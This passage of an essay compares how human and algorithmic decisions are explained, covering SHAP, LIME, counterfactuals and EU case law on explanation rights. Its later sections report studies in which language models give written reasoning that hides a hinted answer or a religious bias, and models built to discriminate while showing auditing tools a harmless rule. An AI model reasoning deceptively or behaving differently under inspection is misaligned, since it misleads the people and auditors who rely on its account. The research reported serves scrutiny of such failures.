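| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

In all three cases, people first felt they understood the human much better than the machine. Having to explain the process lowered their rated understanding of both, but more for the human, so most of the gap disappeared. The remaining gap was largest for recruiters.

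Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. In a further experiment, people's confidence that they knew how they would judge a defendant correlated at 0.76 with their confidence that they understood a judge, but only at 0.48 with their confidence that they understood an algorithm. In another, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist. When they then had to explain the radiologist's work, their ratings of their own understanding fell by only 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 points for participants who had not done the writing. Thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no significant effect.

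The experiments explain a feeling many people have about machines, but they don't show that holding machines to a higher standard is wrong. The participants were members of the public, and a radiologist presumably understands another radiologist better than they do. Bonezzi and colleagues go further and argue that demanding more transparency from "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" than from people may harm society. In a summary of the research, the British Psychological Society noted how much depends on the words "yet more accurate". Someone would have to prove that the algorithm is more accurate for each use.

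### Three replies

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines in two situations. The first is a design fault. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor sent its stability software a wrong reading of the plane's angle and the software pushed the nose down. An explanation at Dennett's intentional level would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high. That doesn't help anyone prevent another crash. They need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Engineers can redesign software far more easily than anyone can change how a brain works, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what the software does.

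The second situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes, which cannot be explained in terms of reasons. They imagine a neural network that recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers describing pixel colours. One factor it relies on might multiply the seventh power of one pixel's value by the cube root of another's. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. A second program might supply a readable approximation, but nobody could check whether it was faithful to the network. They conclude that only a design-level explanation remains.

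The first argument seems right, but it mainly concerns investigators and engineers. It justifies keeping a system open to inspection after something goes wrong, and doesn't require a technical account of every refused loan. The second argument implies that if a system's factors mean nothing to people, a description of its design won't give a refused applicant a reason either. That seems a better argument for avoiding such a system where people are owed reasons than for publishing more detail about it. Credit models are usually less extreme, because each input, such as a missed payment, means something on its own, even if the combinations are hard to follow.

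Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing it, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. This may be the simplest defence of a double standard, because inspecting a model may reveal a company's secrets but doesn't intrude on anyone's mind.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines are as transparent as people, but replies that what matters is what the opacity might hide. The hidden parts of human thinking evolved slowly, are broadly alike in everyone, and go wrong in ways that people have long experience of. Machine-learning systems change quickly and learn from very different data, with different goals. Hill's most dramatic example is that an AI system could destroy humanity while following its instructions in some strange way. A more everyday example is discrimination, because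 a model might find new ways to disadvantage a group and hide them better than a prejudiced person could. Hill says that if humans were as varied and unpredictable as these systems, we shouldn't trust them with decisions either.

The asylum figures somewhat weaken the claim that humans are alike, since two judges in one building can produce very different results. Hill can answer that a harsh judge is a familiar problem, and that legal systems have appeals and rules against bias because people knew what to expect. But if unfamiliar failures are the danger, a fluent explanation of each decision won't reveal them, as Hill himself says of explanations that only sound plausible. His argument therefore supports testing systems for strange errors at least as much as explaining their decisions.

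The philosopher Uwe Peters questions the comparison. He argues that when people give a reason for a decision, they not only describe their thinking but also commit themselves to thinking and acting accordingly, and others criticise them if they don't. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience may be wrong about why she did it. But if she hires an equally inexperienced candidate the next day, her colleagues will ask why. To avoid that, she starts to apply the reason she gave. Her explanation then becomes a better guide to her later decisions, even if it was wrong about the first.

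In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked participants to choose again between the same faces after some had been handed the face they rejected. Peters reports that people who had accepted the swap and given reasons for the face they were handed tended to pick it over the one they originally preferred. Strandberg and colleagues told some people that they had expressed the opposite of their real political view. Many accepted it, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the view. These results count against the idea that participants were only humouring the experimenter, since politeness would not explain why their later choices changed.

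By contrast, a post-hoc explanation has no effect on the model it describes. If it attributes a risk score to age when the model relied on ethnicity, the model will keep relying on ethnicity, and the explanation will stay wrong until someone corrects it. Peters also warns that people may trust explanations written to sound human because they assume that whoever gives a reason will stick to it.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. Part of his evidence is also weak. He infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons from how rarely others accuse them of inconsistency, but inconsistency often goes unnoticed. Ana sees her own refusal letter but not Ben's, and the insurance company didn't know how much its underwriters disagreed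 until somebody checked.

### If reasons are commitments

People can only partly report what caused their decisions, and if Peters is broadly right, their reasons matter more as commitments than as reports of causes. In that case, one common argument against machines fails, namely that human officials can tell people what really produced a decision while machines can't.

Zerilli and colleagues are still right that a refused applicant rarely needs to know how the system is designed, but that doesn't show that a machine's list of factors is as good as an official's reasons. If an official tells Ana that savings over £3,000 rule her out, she can insist that the official apply the same limit to Ben, another applicant. If a program produces the same sentence to summarise a complex model, the model may treat Ben differently even if his savings are also over £3,000, and nobody has committed to applying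 the limit to him.

The deployer can make the commitment that the model can't. A bank, for example, can state a reason as its own policy, check whether the model's decisions follow it, and change or overrule the model when they don't. American courts already hold agencies to their stated grounds under the *Chenery* rule. On this view, the important question about an automated decision is whether the deployer will apply the stated reason in the next case.

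Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) reach a similar position through different reasoning in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct.

The arguments of Hill and of Günther and Kasirzadeh still hold almost entirely, because neither depends on what human reasons are. A commitment to treat savings in a certain way does not reveal a faulty sensor or a new form of discrimination.

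The actual cause of a decision still matters when people discriminate. A recruiter could reject women, write "lack of experience" every time, and sincerely believe it. That reason commits her to applying the same standard to men, but any inconsistency would show only if someone compared the women she rejected with the men she hired. A model is easier to test, because an investigator can run the same record through it twice, changing only the applicant's sex or a detail that hints at it, and see whether the score changes. Nobody can do this with the recruiter, who will remember the first application when she reads the second.

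## What can an explanation of a machine's decision tell people?

Running a record through a model twice, with one detail changed, can expose discrimination. Most methods of explaining a complex model work similarly, by altering an applicant's record, measuring how the score changes, and summarising the results. Because the methods use different alterations and summaries, they can produce several accurate explanations of the same refusal.

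### Models that people can read

An interpretable model needs no such method. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) fits a small decision tree to a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree applies at most three tests to each applicant. It rejected one applicant because the loan would run for more than 31 months and the applicant's current account fell into a category the tree treats as risky. Anyone can check those two facts and predict that the tree will reject another applicant who shares them.

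According to the data, that applicant was a good credit risk, so the decision was wrong even though the reason for it was completely clear. Being able to read a rule does not establish that the rule is good. Whether readable models make more mistakes than complex ones is a separate question.

### Dividing a score between its causes

Suppose a lender uses a model that nobody can interpret, and the model estimates that an applicant, Carla, has a 40 percent risk of default. To find out why, the lender starts with reference values, such as the typical income and debt of its existing borrowers, and replaces them with Carla's details one at a time.

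| Carla's details entered | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income only | 16% |
| Debt only | 22% |
| Income and debt | 40% |

Carla's income and debt together add 30 points to the reference risk, but the split between them depends on which the lender enters first. Income adds 6 points and debt 24 if income goes first, while income adds 18 and debt 12 if debt goes first. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to the same kind of problem, how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. His method averages each contribution over every possible order. Income's share is therefore (6 + 18)/2 = 12 points, and debt's share is (12 + 24)/2 = 18 points.

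For a model with n characteristics, the share of characteristic i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of characteristics that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of characteristics in the set. v(S) is the predicted risk when the model receives the applicant's own values for everything in S and reference values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change in predicted risk when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, which for Carla is always one half. A model with 20 characteristics has more than a million combinations to score, so SHAP, the best-known software for calculating these shares, often estimates them.

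Shapley shares always add up to the whole difference, here 30 points, which makes them convenient for ranking the reasons in a refusal letter. But the shares depend partly on a convention that isn't visible in the total. Income alone adds 6 points and debt alone adds 12. The remaining 12 arise only because Carla has both a low income and high debt, and the formula splits them equally between the two.

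If Carla raised her income to the reference value, her risk would fall to 22 percent, because both income's 12 points and the combined effect would disappear. If she planned around the 12 points alone, she might expect 28 percent. Lowering her debt to the reference value instead would leave a risk of 16 percent. Whether either change is enough depends on the lender's cut-off, which is not in the formula.

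| Lender refuses above | Carla restores only her income (22%) | Carla restores only her debt (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Approved | Approved |
| 20% | Refused | Approved |
| 15% | Refused | Refused |

The shares are 12 and 18 in every row. With a 15 percent cut-off, Carla could get a letter that correctly gives debt as the main reason, spend two years paying her debt down to the reference value, and be refused again. A correct attribution may therefore not show her how to get approved. She would have to change both factors, or move one well past its reference value, and only running the model again could confirm that this would work.

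The explanation also depends on the choice of reference values. If the lender compared Carla only with people who owe as much as she does, the starting risk would be 22 percent, and income would account for all of the remaining 18 points and debt for none. The main reason for Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant also changed with the comparison group.

### A straight line near the applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced another popular method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in 2016. It generates many imaginary applicants who resemble Carla, collects the model's score for each, and fits a linear formula to those scores. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Even if the model is very complicated, a linear formula may describe it reasonably well for people similar to one applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the fit as the average of (g − p)²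 over the imaginary applicants, where g is the formula's prediction and p is the model's.

A simplified version shows how this can differ from Shapley's method. Suppose we fit a line to only three records, Carla's own and the two that each differ from hers in one respect. The line gives income 18 points and debt 24, which is how much each change would lower the risk by itself. But if Carla changed both, the line would predict an impossible risk of 40 − 18 − 24 = −2 percent, while the model predicts 10 percent.

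One method attributes 12 and 18 points and the other 18 and 24, though the arithmetic is correct in both. They differ because Shapley's method divides up the whole distance from the reference values, while the line describes small changes from Carla's current position. An applicant who receives one set of numbers has no way of knowing that the lender could have sent a different set.

Running the same method again can also produce a different explanation. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods on the basis of published research. They gave LIME the lowest mark on a five-point scale for stability, because it generates made-up applicants at random and so its results vary from run to run. SHAP got four out of five. These marks are expert judgements, but it is well known that LIME's explanations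 depend on how wide a neighbourhood the lender samples, and SHAP's on the reference data.

The invented applicants also make deception possible. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that could tell real records from the artificial ones that explanation software generates. The models discriminated when they scored real people but applied a harmless rule to the artificial records, so the software often produced a harmless-looking explanation of a discriminatory decision. This deception takes deliberate effort, and later researchers have worked on defences, but auditors still have good reason to run experiments on real records instead of accepting the deployer's explanations.

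### The smallest change that would win approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a record close to the applicant's that would have received the opposite decision. With a 20 percent cut-off, Carla might learn that the lender would have approved her if her debt had been at the reference value. With a 15 percent cut-off, the explanation would have to mention income as well. Because counterfactual explanations take account of the cut-off, they work much better for recourse than a list of shares. They also let the lender keep the model's workings secret.

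However, someone has to define "close" by deciding, for example, whether £100 more in monthly pay is a bigger change than £1,000 less debt. Sovrano and colleagues point out that these methods also rely on assumptions about which details a person can change independently. If Carla empties her savings to pay off her debt, and the model counts savings too, she may still be refused despite following the explanation.

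Some counterfactuals are absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to the German data without limiting its size, and looked for the rejected applicant who was closest to approval. This person had asked to borrow 1,344, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382 with everything else the same. The explanation is useful as recourse, because the applicant only has to ask for slightly more money. It also looks like proof that something has gone wrong, and many writers have hoped that explanations would help people contest decisions in this way.

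### What would justify overturning a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the hope is mostly misplaced. The absurd counterfactual shows that the tree treats two nearly identical requests differently. If both requests should get the same answer, one answer is wrong, but the mistake could be the approval, and the lender could fix the inconsistency by refusing both.

In one constructed example, a small model estimates the chance of repayment for the weaker half of applicants at twice its true value, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate exceeds 50 percent. An applicant with a true chance of 20 percent gets an estimate of 40 percent, and the lender correctly refuses the loan. A similar applicant with a true chance of 26 percent gets an estimate of 52 percent, and the lender mistakenly approves the loan. The refused applicant can point to the other and complain of unequal treatment,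 even though the refusal was correct.

LIME gives even weaker grounds. If it shows that a higher income counts against Carla, and common sense is correct that it should count in her favour, then some of the model's estimates near her are inaccurate, but they may all still be on the correct side of the cut-off. The argument also applies to Anchors, which looks for a short rule, such as "long loan and risky account", under which the model almost always gives the same decision to similar people. If that rule conflicts with a sound human rule, the model decides some nearby case wrongly, but the conflict doesn't show which one.

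All of this assumes that the human intuition is right, which it often isn't. A lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old applicant differently from an 18-year-old, however similar they are otherwise.

The proofs don't cover Shapley values, but Carla's example suggests the same conclusion. The shares of 12 and 18 points describe how the model reached 40 percent, and they would be the same if her true risk were 12 percent.

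Freiesleben and colleagues use a lender's own policies to judge whether it should reverse a refusal. They call a refusal normatively wrong if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically wrong if her true risk, given the kinds of facts the lender uses, was within the lender's limit. They then name three kinds of evidence.

The most straightforward ground for contesting a decision is a wrong fact in the record. If the lender's file on Carla lists someone else's debt, and the model approves her once the file is corrected, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without rejecting its own model's result. To show this, Carla needs to see her data and have what-if access, meaning she can run a limited number of altered records through the model. Huang and Grote recommend something similar. They find that a single counterfactual chosen by the lender is a poor tool for detecting data errors,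 and would let people test a limited number of their own.

Disagreement among equally good models, called predictive multiplicity, is another kind of evidence. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so a lender could produce 100 models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about Carla. Suppose 70 would refuse her and 30 would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong.

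This seems to be a weaker ground than a factual error. With a 70 to 30 split in its favour, a careful lender could reply that it follows the majority. The evidence is strongest near an even split, where the applicant's result depends almost entirely on which model the lender happened to keep.

The remaining kind is relevant information that the model never considered. If software accuses a student of cheating, the student can produce dated drafts of the essay. Carla might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such information with a theorem that basing ideal predictions on more evidence does not, on average, increase the number of wrong decisions. The theorem as stated is too strong because it counts every mistake equally, which is appropriate only when the cut-off for a decision is 50 percent.

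Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20 percent, and 100 people apply, each with an estimated risk of 15 percent. The lender approves them all, and about 15 default. If it had new evidence that half had a 5 percent risk and half a 25 percent risk, it would refuse the riskier 50, of whom about 37 would have repaid, so it would make more mistakes. But a 20 percent cut-off implies that the lender considers a default four times as costly as a lost customer, and by that measure the new decisions cost less. The principle that lenders should consider extra evidence therefore still holds when decisions are judged by their cost rather than by the number of mistakes.

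Applying it is harder. The model has no input for a job contract, so an employee has to judge how much the contract changes the risk, and Carla has to persuade that employee. The paper accepts that all this could be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but argues that it may be questionable whether a lender should automate decisions if it can't help people contest them.

Explanations that reveal an error somewhere, without showing which decision was wrong, are still useful to a different reader, the supervisor. A supervisor has reason to examine the model whether the wrong answer went to the refused applicant or to the neighbour.

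### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. It can also write out a chain of thought, the steps it produces before answering. Both resemble an official's reasons more than a list of weights does, so it matters whether they reflect what produced the answer.

Researchers often plant a hint in a problem to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the steps fit, but its written solution read like an ordinary calculation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained to reason step by step mentioned a hint less than 20 percent of the time when they relied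 on it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the objection that leaving out a hint may make the written steps incomplete without making them false. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that the steps tend to be faithful when a model can't do the task without them. Neither reply helps a refused applicant much. An incomplete account may leave out the factor she could challenge, and a model can usually approve or refuse a loan without writing out any steps.

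In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, mostly from 2025, pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one respect, and checked whether the models cited that difference. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the religious detail changed the decision, the written reasoning cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

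That result resembles the stocking experiment, in which shoppers cited quality and never position. The hidden effects were small, typically between 2 and 6 points, and the models' stated reasons did include many other factors that influenced them. But an applicant who read only her own refusal could not have found the effect of religion, because detecting it took thousands of paired applications.

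The reasons a model gives can be unreliable too, even when nothing sensitive is involved. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked five models, one of them in four settings, to match 100 invented clients with financial advisers and to name the three client characteristics that mattered most. They then changed the characteristics one at a time and counted how often the recommendation changed. In 58 percent of responses, a characteristic the model left out affected the recommendation more than at least one it named.

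Across all clients, however, the characteristics that models named most often were also the ones that mattered most, with a correlation of 0.90. Within a single response, the order of the three named reasons correlated with their measured effect at only 0.35 on average. The stated reasons were therefore a good guide to how the models choose advisers in general but a poor guide to why one client got a particular adviser, and a refused applicant needs an explanation of the individual decision. People's reports of what they weighed were more accurate in the work by Morris and colleagues, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a fair comparison.

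People can also look for an explanation in a model's internal activity, rather than rely on the model's own account. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that translate this activity into words or labelled features. A second AI system had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the first model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with the tools than when it read only the conversation, although similar tools had helped in earlier tests where researchers deliberately planted an odd behaviour.

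Experiments were more informative. One model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's inputs were named "max" and "min", but made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The misleading names had evidently caused the error. A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars, which is cheap for a disputed loan but expensive for every decision a content moderation system makes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that there is still no agreed standard for checking whether a model's reasoning is faithful. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect tests like these.

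### True reasons that don't help

Many organisations could avoid the problem of hidden causes by letting fixed rules decide and using a language model only to explain the result. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that the explanation can still fail. In one test case, a family applies for public housing in the United States but has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to exclude it. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because it still owns the home.

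The study calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asks for. It defines a reason as a set of facts that guarantees refusal, but would not if any fact were removed. When several reasons apply, an explanation that cites just one is recourse-valid only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others.

Carla's case fits this definition if each of her details can take only its present value or the reference value. With a 15 percent cut-off, her low income and her high debt are each enough to guarantee refusal. An explanation that cites only one of these separate reasons can't help her, because the other would still guarantee refusal. With a 25 percent cut-off, the only reason is the combination of low income and high debt, so she can avoid refusal by changing either one.

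Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven rule systems, three for American public benefits and four for access to computer systems. In six of the seven, for at least 95 percent of the refusals with several reasons, no single correct reason was enough to give recourse, meaning a way to get the refusal reversed. The share of explanations that gave recourse in these cases varied widely.

| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
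|---|---|
| 11 smaller open models | 23–70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44–97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92–99% |

Even the leading models did worse when four or more separate reasons applied, averaging 84 percent. Letting the open models reason at length before answering helped a lot but did not remove this decline.

The usual checks missed the failures. Three language models acting as judges gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a high mark for correctness. When one explanation gave recourse and another didn't, those marks ranked the first higher only 56 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the judges were asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best one ranked them correctly 97 percent of the time. At least in this case, the judges could find the problem, but rating correctness didn't require them to look for it.

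Asking for every applicable rule improved all 14 of the open models that had room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three smaller models to tell people exactly what to change did not help. Following their advice exactly led to approval only 17 to 21 percent of the time. The most reliable remedy was to calculate all the reasons from the rules and give them to the model, which raised the same three models to an average of 95 percent.

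These figures don't show how often real applicants get useless explanations. The study gave equal weight to every possible combination of facts, including rare ones, and no human applicants took part. It also found that in the three benefit systems, between 45 and 86 percent of the refusals with several reasons depended on something the applicant couldn't change, such as immigration status. The most useful explanation in those cases would be that reapplying is pointless, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations included this.

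### How explanations compare with justifications

The letter about the family's assets justified the refusal by citing a valid rule and a true fact that together were enough to make it correct, but it didn't help the family plan. Following the advice to borrow 38 more would have won approval, but the advice gave no reason to think the refusal was right. None of the methods in this table provides a complete justification.

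| Explanation | What Carla learns | What a justification would add |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The exact rule that the lender applied | Grounds for thinking the rule is sound |
| Shapley shares | How much each detail added to her score | A policy on acceptable risk, and evidence that the score is accurate |
| LIME | How the score changes for people much like her | The same policy and evidence |
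| Counterfactual | A change that would have won approval | A reason why that change should matter |
| Language model's reasons | A readable account that may omit the real cause | A rule that the lender stands by in other cases |

A justification also commits the lender in later cases, as Ana's refusal letter committed the town official, but most of these explanations don't. Dev owes as much as Carla but has the reference income. His predicted risk is 22 percent, and his debt accounts for 12 points of that, compared with 18 for Carla. With a 25 percent cut-off, the lender refuses her and approves him. The lender hasn't broken its word, because "your debt added 18 points" doesn't commit it to anything about the next person with the same debt.

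The lender could commit itself by stating its cut-off as a policy, which would apply equally to Dev. But the policy would justify refusing Carla only if her estimated risk were credible. Evidence of that comes from validating the model, and none of the explanation methods can provide it.

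## What does the law require outside criminal justice?

General laws on automated decisions mostly require deployers to describe how a system reached its result, and far less often require evidence that the result was right. Some apply only when no person took a real part in the decision, while others apply whenever a system had a large influence on it. A refused applicant's rights may therefore depend on where she lives, whether an employee looked at her file, and when a vendor first sold the model.

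### The European rule on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A deployer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the deployer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

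Separate articles require deployers to tell people in advance that they make decisions of this kind, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for the same information, including after a refusal.

The word "solely" limits all of this. The barristers' chambers Cloisters notes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word has long worried lawyers, because a deployer might escape the rule by having an employee approve the computer's decision. Credit bureaus had another way to avoid the rule, by saying that they only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

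### When the score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), rejected that reply in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

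In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank would have owed OQ an explanation but generally wouldn't have had the information to give one. The credit bureau would have owed her nothing, even though it knew how it had calculated the score. The court solved this instance of Bovens's problem of many hands by placing the duty to explain on the bureau, which had the information.

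The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a deployer can breach even if nobody complains. A score that lenders rely on this heavily is therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covers it. Germany has a statute on credit scoring, but the referring court seriously doubted that it was enough, because the statute regulates how companies use scores and not how bureaus produce them.

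The ruling means that a loan officer's signature doesn't necessarily take a score outside Article 22. If officers nearly always follow the bureau's score, the bureau has already made the decision. But an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome depended on facts the judges took from the German court. A bureau could argue that loan officers often overrule its score. The ruling's effect is also less clear when a bank builds its own model. The judges were worried about a gap between two companies, which doesn't exist when the bank holds all the information itself.

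### Did the GDPR create a right to an explanation?

Scholars had argued for years about whether Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to an explanation of her own case or only to a general description of the system. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71 of its preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied a year later in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting the right into the binding text but left it in the preamble. They also noted that Article 15 repeats the wording of the articles on advance notice. A deployer gives advance notice before making any decision, so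 that wording can only refer to how the system works in general.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining how a system works can be neatly separated from explaining a specific decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands the system and knows her own data can work out why she got her result. This is true of a table of points, but it is of little help to someone facing a model with four thousand numbers in it.

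The wording alone could not settle the argument. Dutch judges had already used Article 15 to order Uber to explain some automated decisions about its drivers, but a ruling for the whole EU came only in February 2025, in a case about a cheap phone contract.

### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

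In October 2019 the Austrian court ruled against the bureau, finding that it had not given CK enough information to understand how it calculated her score. The bureau had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which could describe many different formulas.

CK then tried to enforce her victory. The city authority in Vienna refused to help, on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the bureau had disclosed nothing new since losing. CK challenged this too, and the next court appointed an expert to say what the bureau owed her. The expert's minimum list was long:

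- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answers, which would have required the bureau to supply a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

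Dun & Bradstreet told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation therefore seemed to be false. The Viennese court asked the CJEU whether a person has a right to check if an explanation is true, since otherwise any deployer could send an incorrect one without much risk.

### What counts as an explanation

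In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it gave. The court reasoned from the law's purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person give her view on a decision and contest it, but she can't usefully do either without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15 has to give her a right to that explanation.

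The deployer must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data, and she must be able to understand which of her data it used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to follow. Sending her the formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this standard, because most people couldn't understand either. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the deployer from this duty, so a lender can't defend a boosted credit model by saying that nobody could explain it.

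For credit profiles, the CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer.

The judges also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the assessment sent to the operator and the one it described to CK. A deployer therefore can't use one model and explain a simpler one instead. The CJEU did not discuss post-hoc methods such as LIME, but a strict national court could find some of their explanations inadequate, since it is debatable whether LIME's straight line is a principle the lender "actually applied".

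### What happens to trade secrets

Under the ruling, a deployer that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

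Austrian law had generally excluded access to information when it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country can't decide the outcome in advance. The outcome may still favour the company, but the company must still provide some information.

Eric Loomis would have been better off under this procedure, because a European court could have examined the COMPAS weights privately and judged whether Northpointe's description was accurate.

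### A real right or a hollow one?

On the favourable reading, the two judgments together mean that a credit bureau can no longer send people to the bank for an explanation, a deployer can't refuse one because its system is complex, and a judge will inspect anything claimed to be secret. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU stressed that an explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

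Sceptics can point to what CK did not get. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it said expressly that a formula alone would not be enough. The GDPR separately guarantees her access to her personal data, so she can check whether they are correct, but she can't check the explanation against the model. If she suspects that the explanation is false, she has to persuade an authority or a court to examine it. She had already spent more than five years on the dispute after winning her first case, which few people would do over €10 a month.

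A counterfactual explanation also rarely gives the applicant grounds to overturn the refusal, as Freiesleben and colleagues showed. A credit bureau could explain a worthless score perfectly and still comply with Article 15.

Both readings seem right about different complaints. The right is strong when an explanation would expose a wrong fact or a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, as in CK's case, but weak when the data are correct and the complaint is that the score predicts badly. Other GDPR duties address poor prediction. In its SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a national law authorising fully automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. The deployer must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, such as accuracy. A supervisor can ask for that evidence, but the explanation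 an applicant receives under Article 15 need not contain it.

### Credit decisions from November 2026

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further for loans. Since 20 November 2026, Article 18 has required national laws to protect applicants whenever a check on their ability to repay *involves* automated processing of personal data. The word "solely" does not appear, so applicants are protected even when a loan officer reads the score and then decides for herself.

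The applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result. The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks in these checks.

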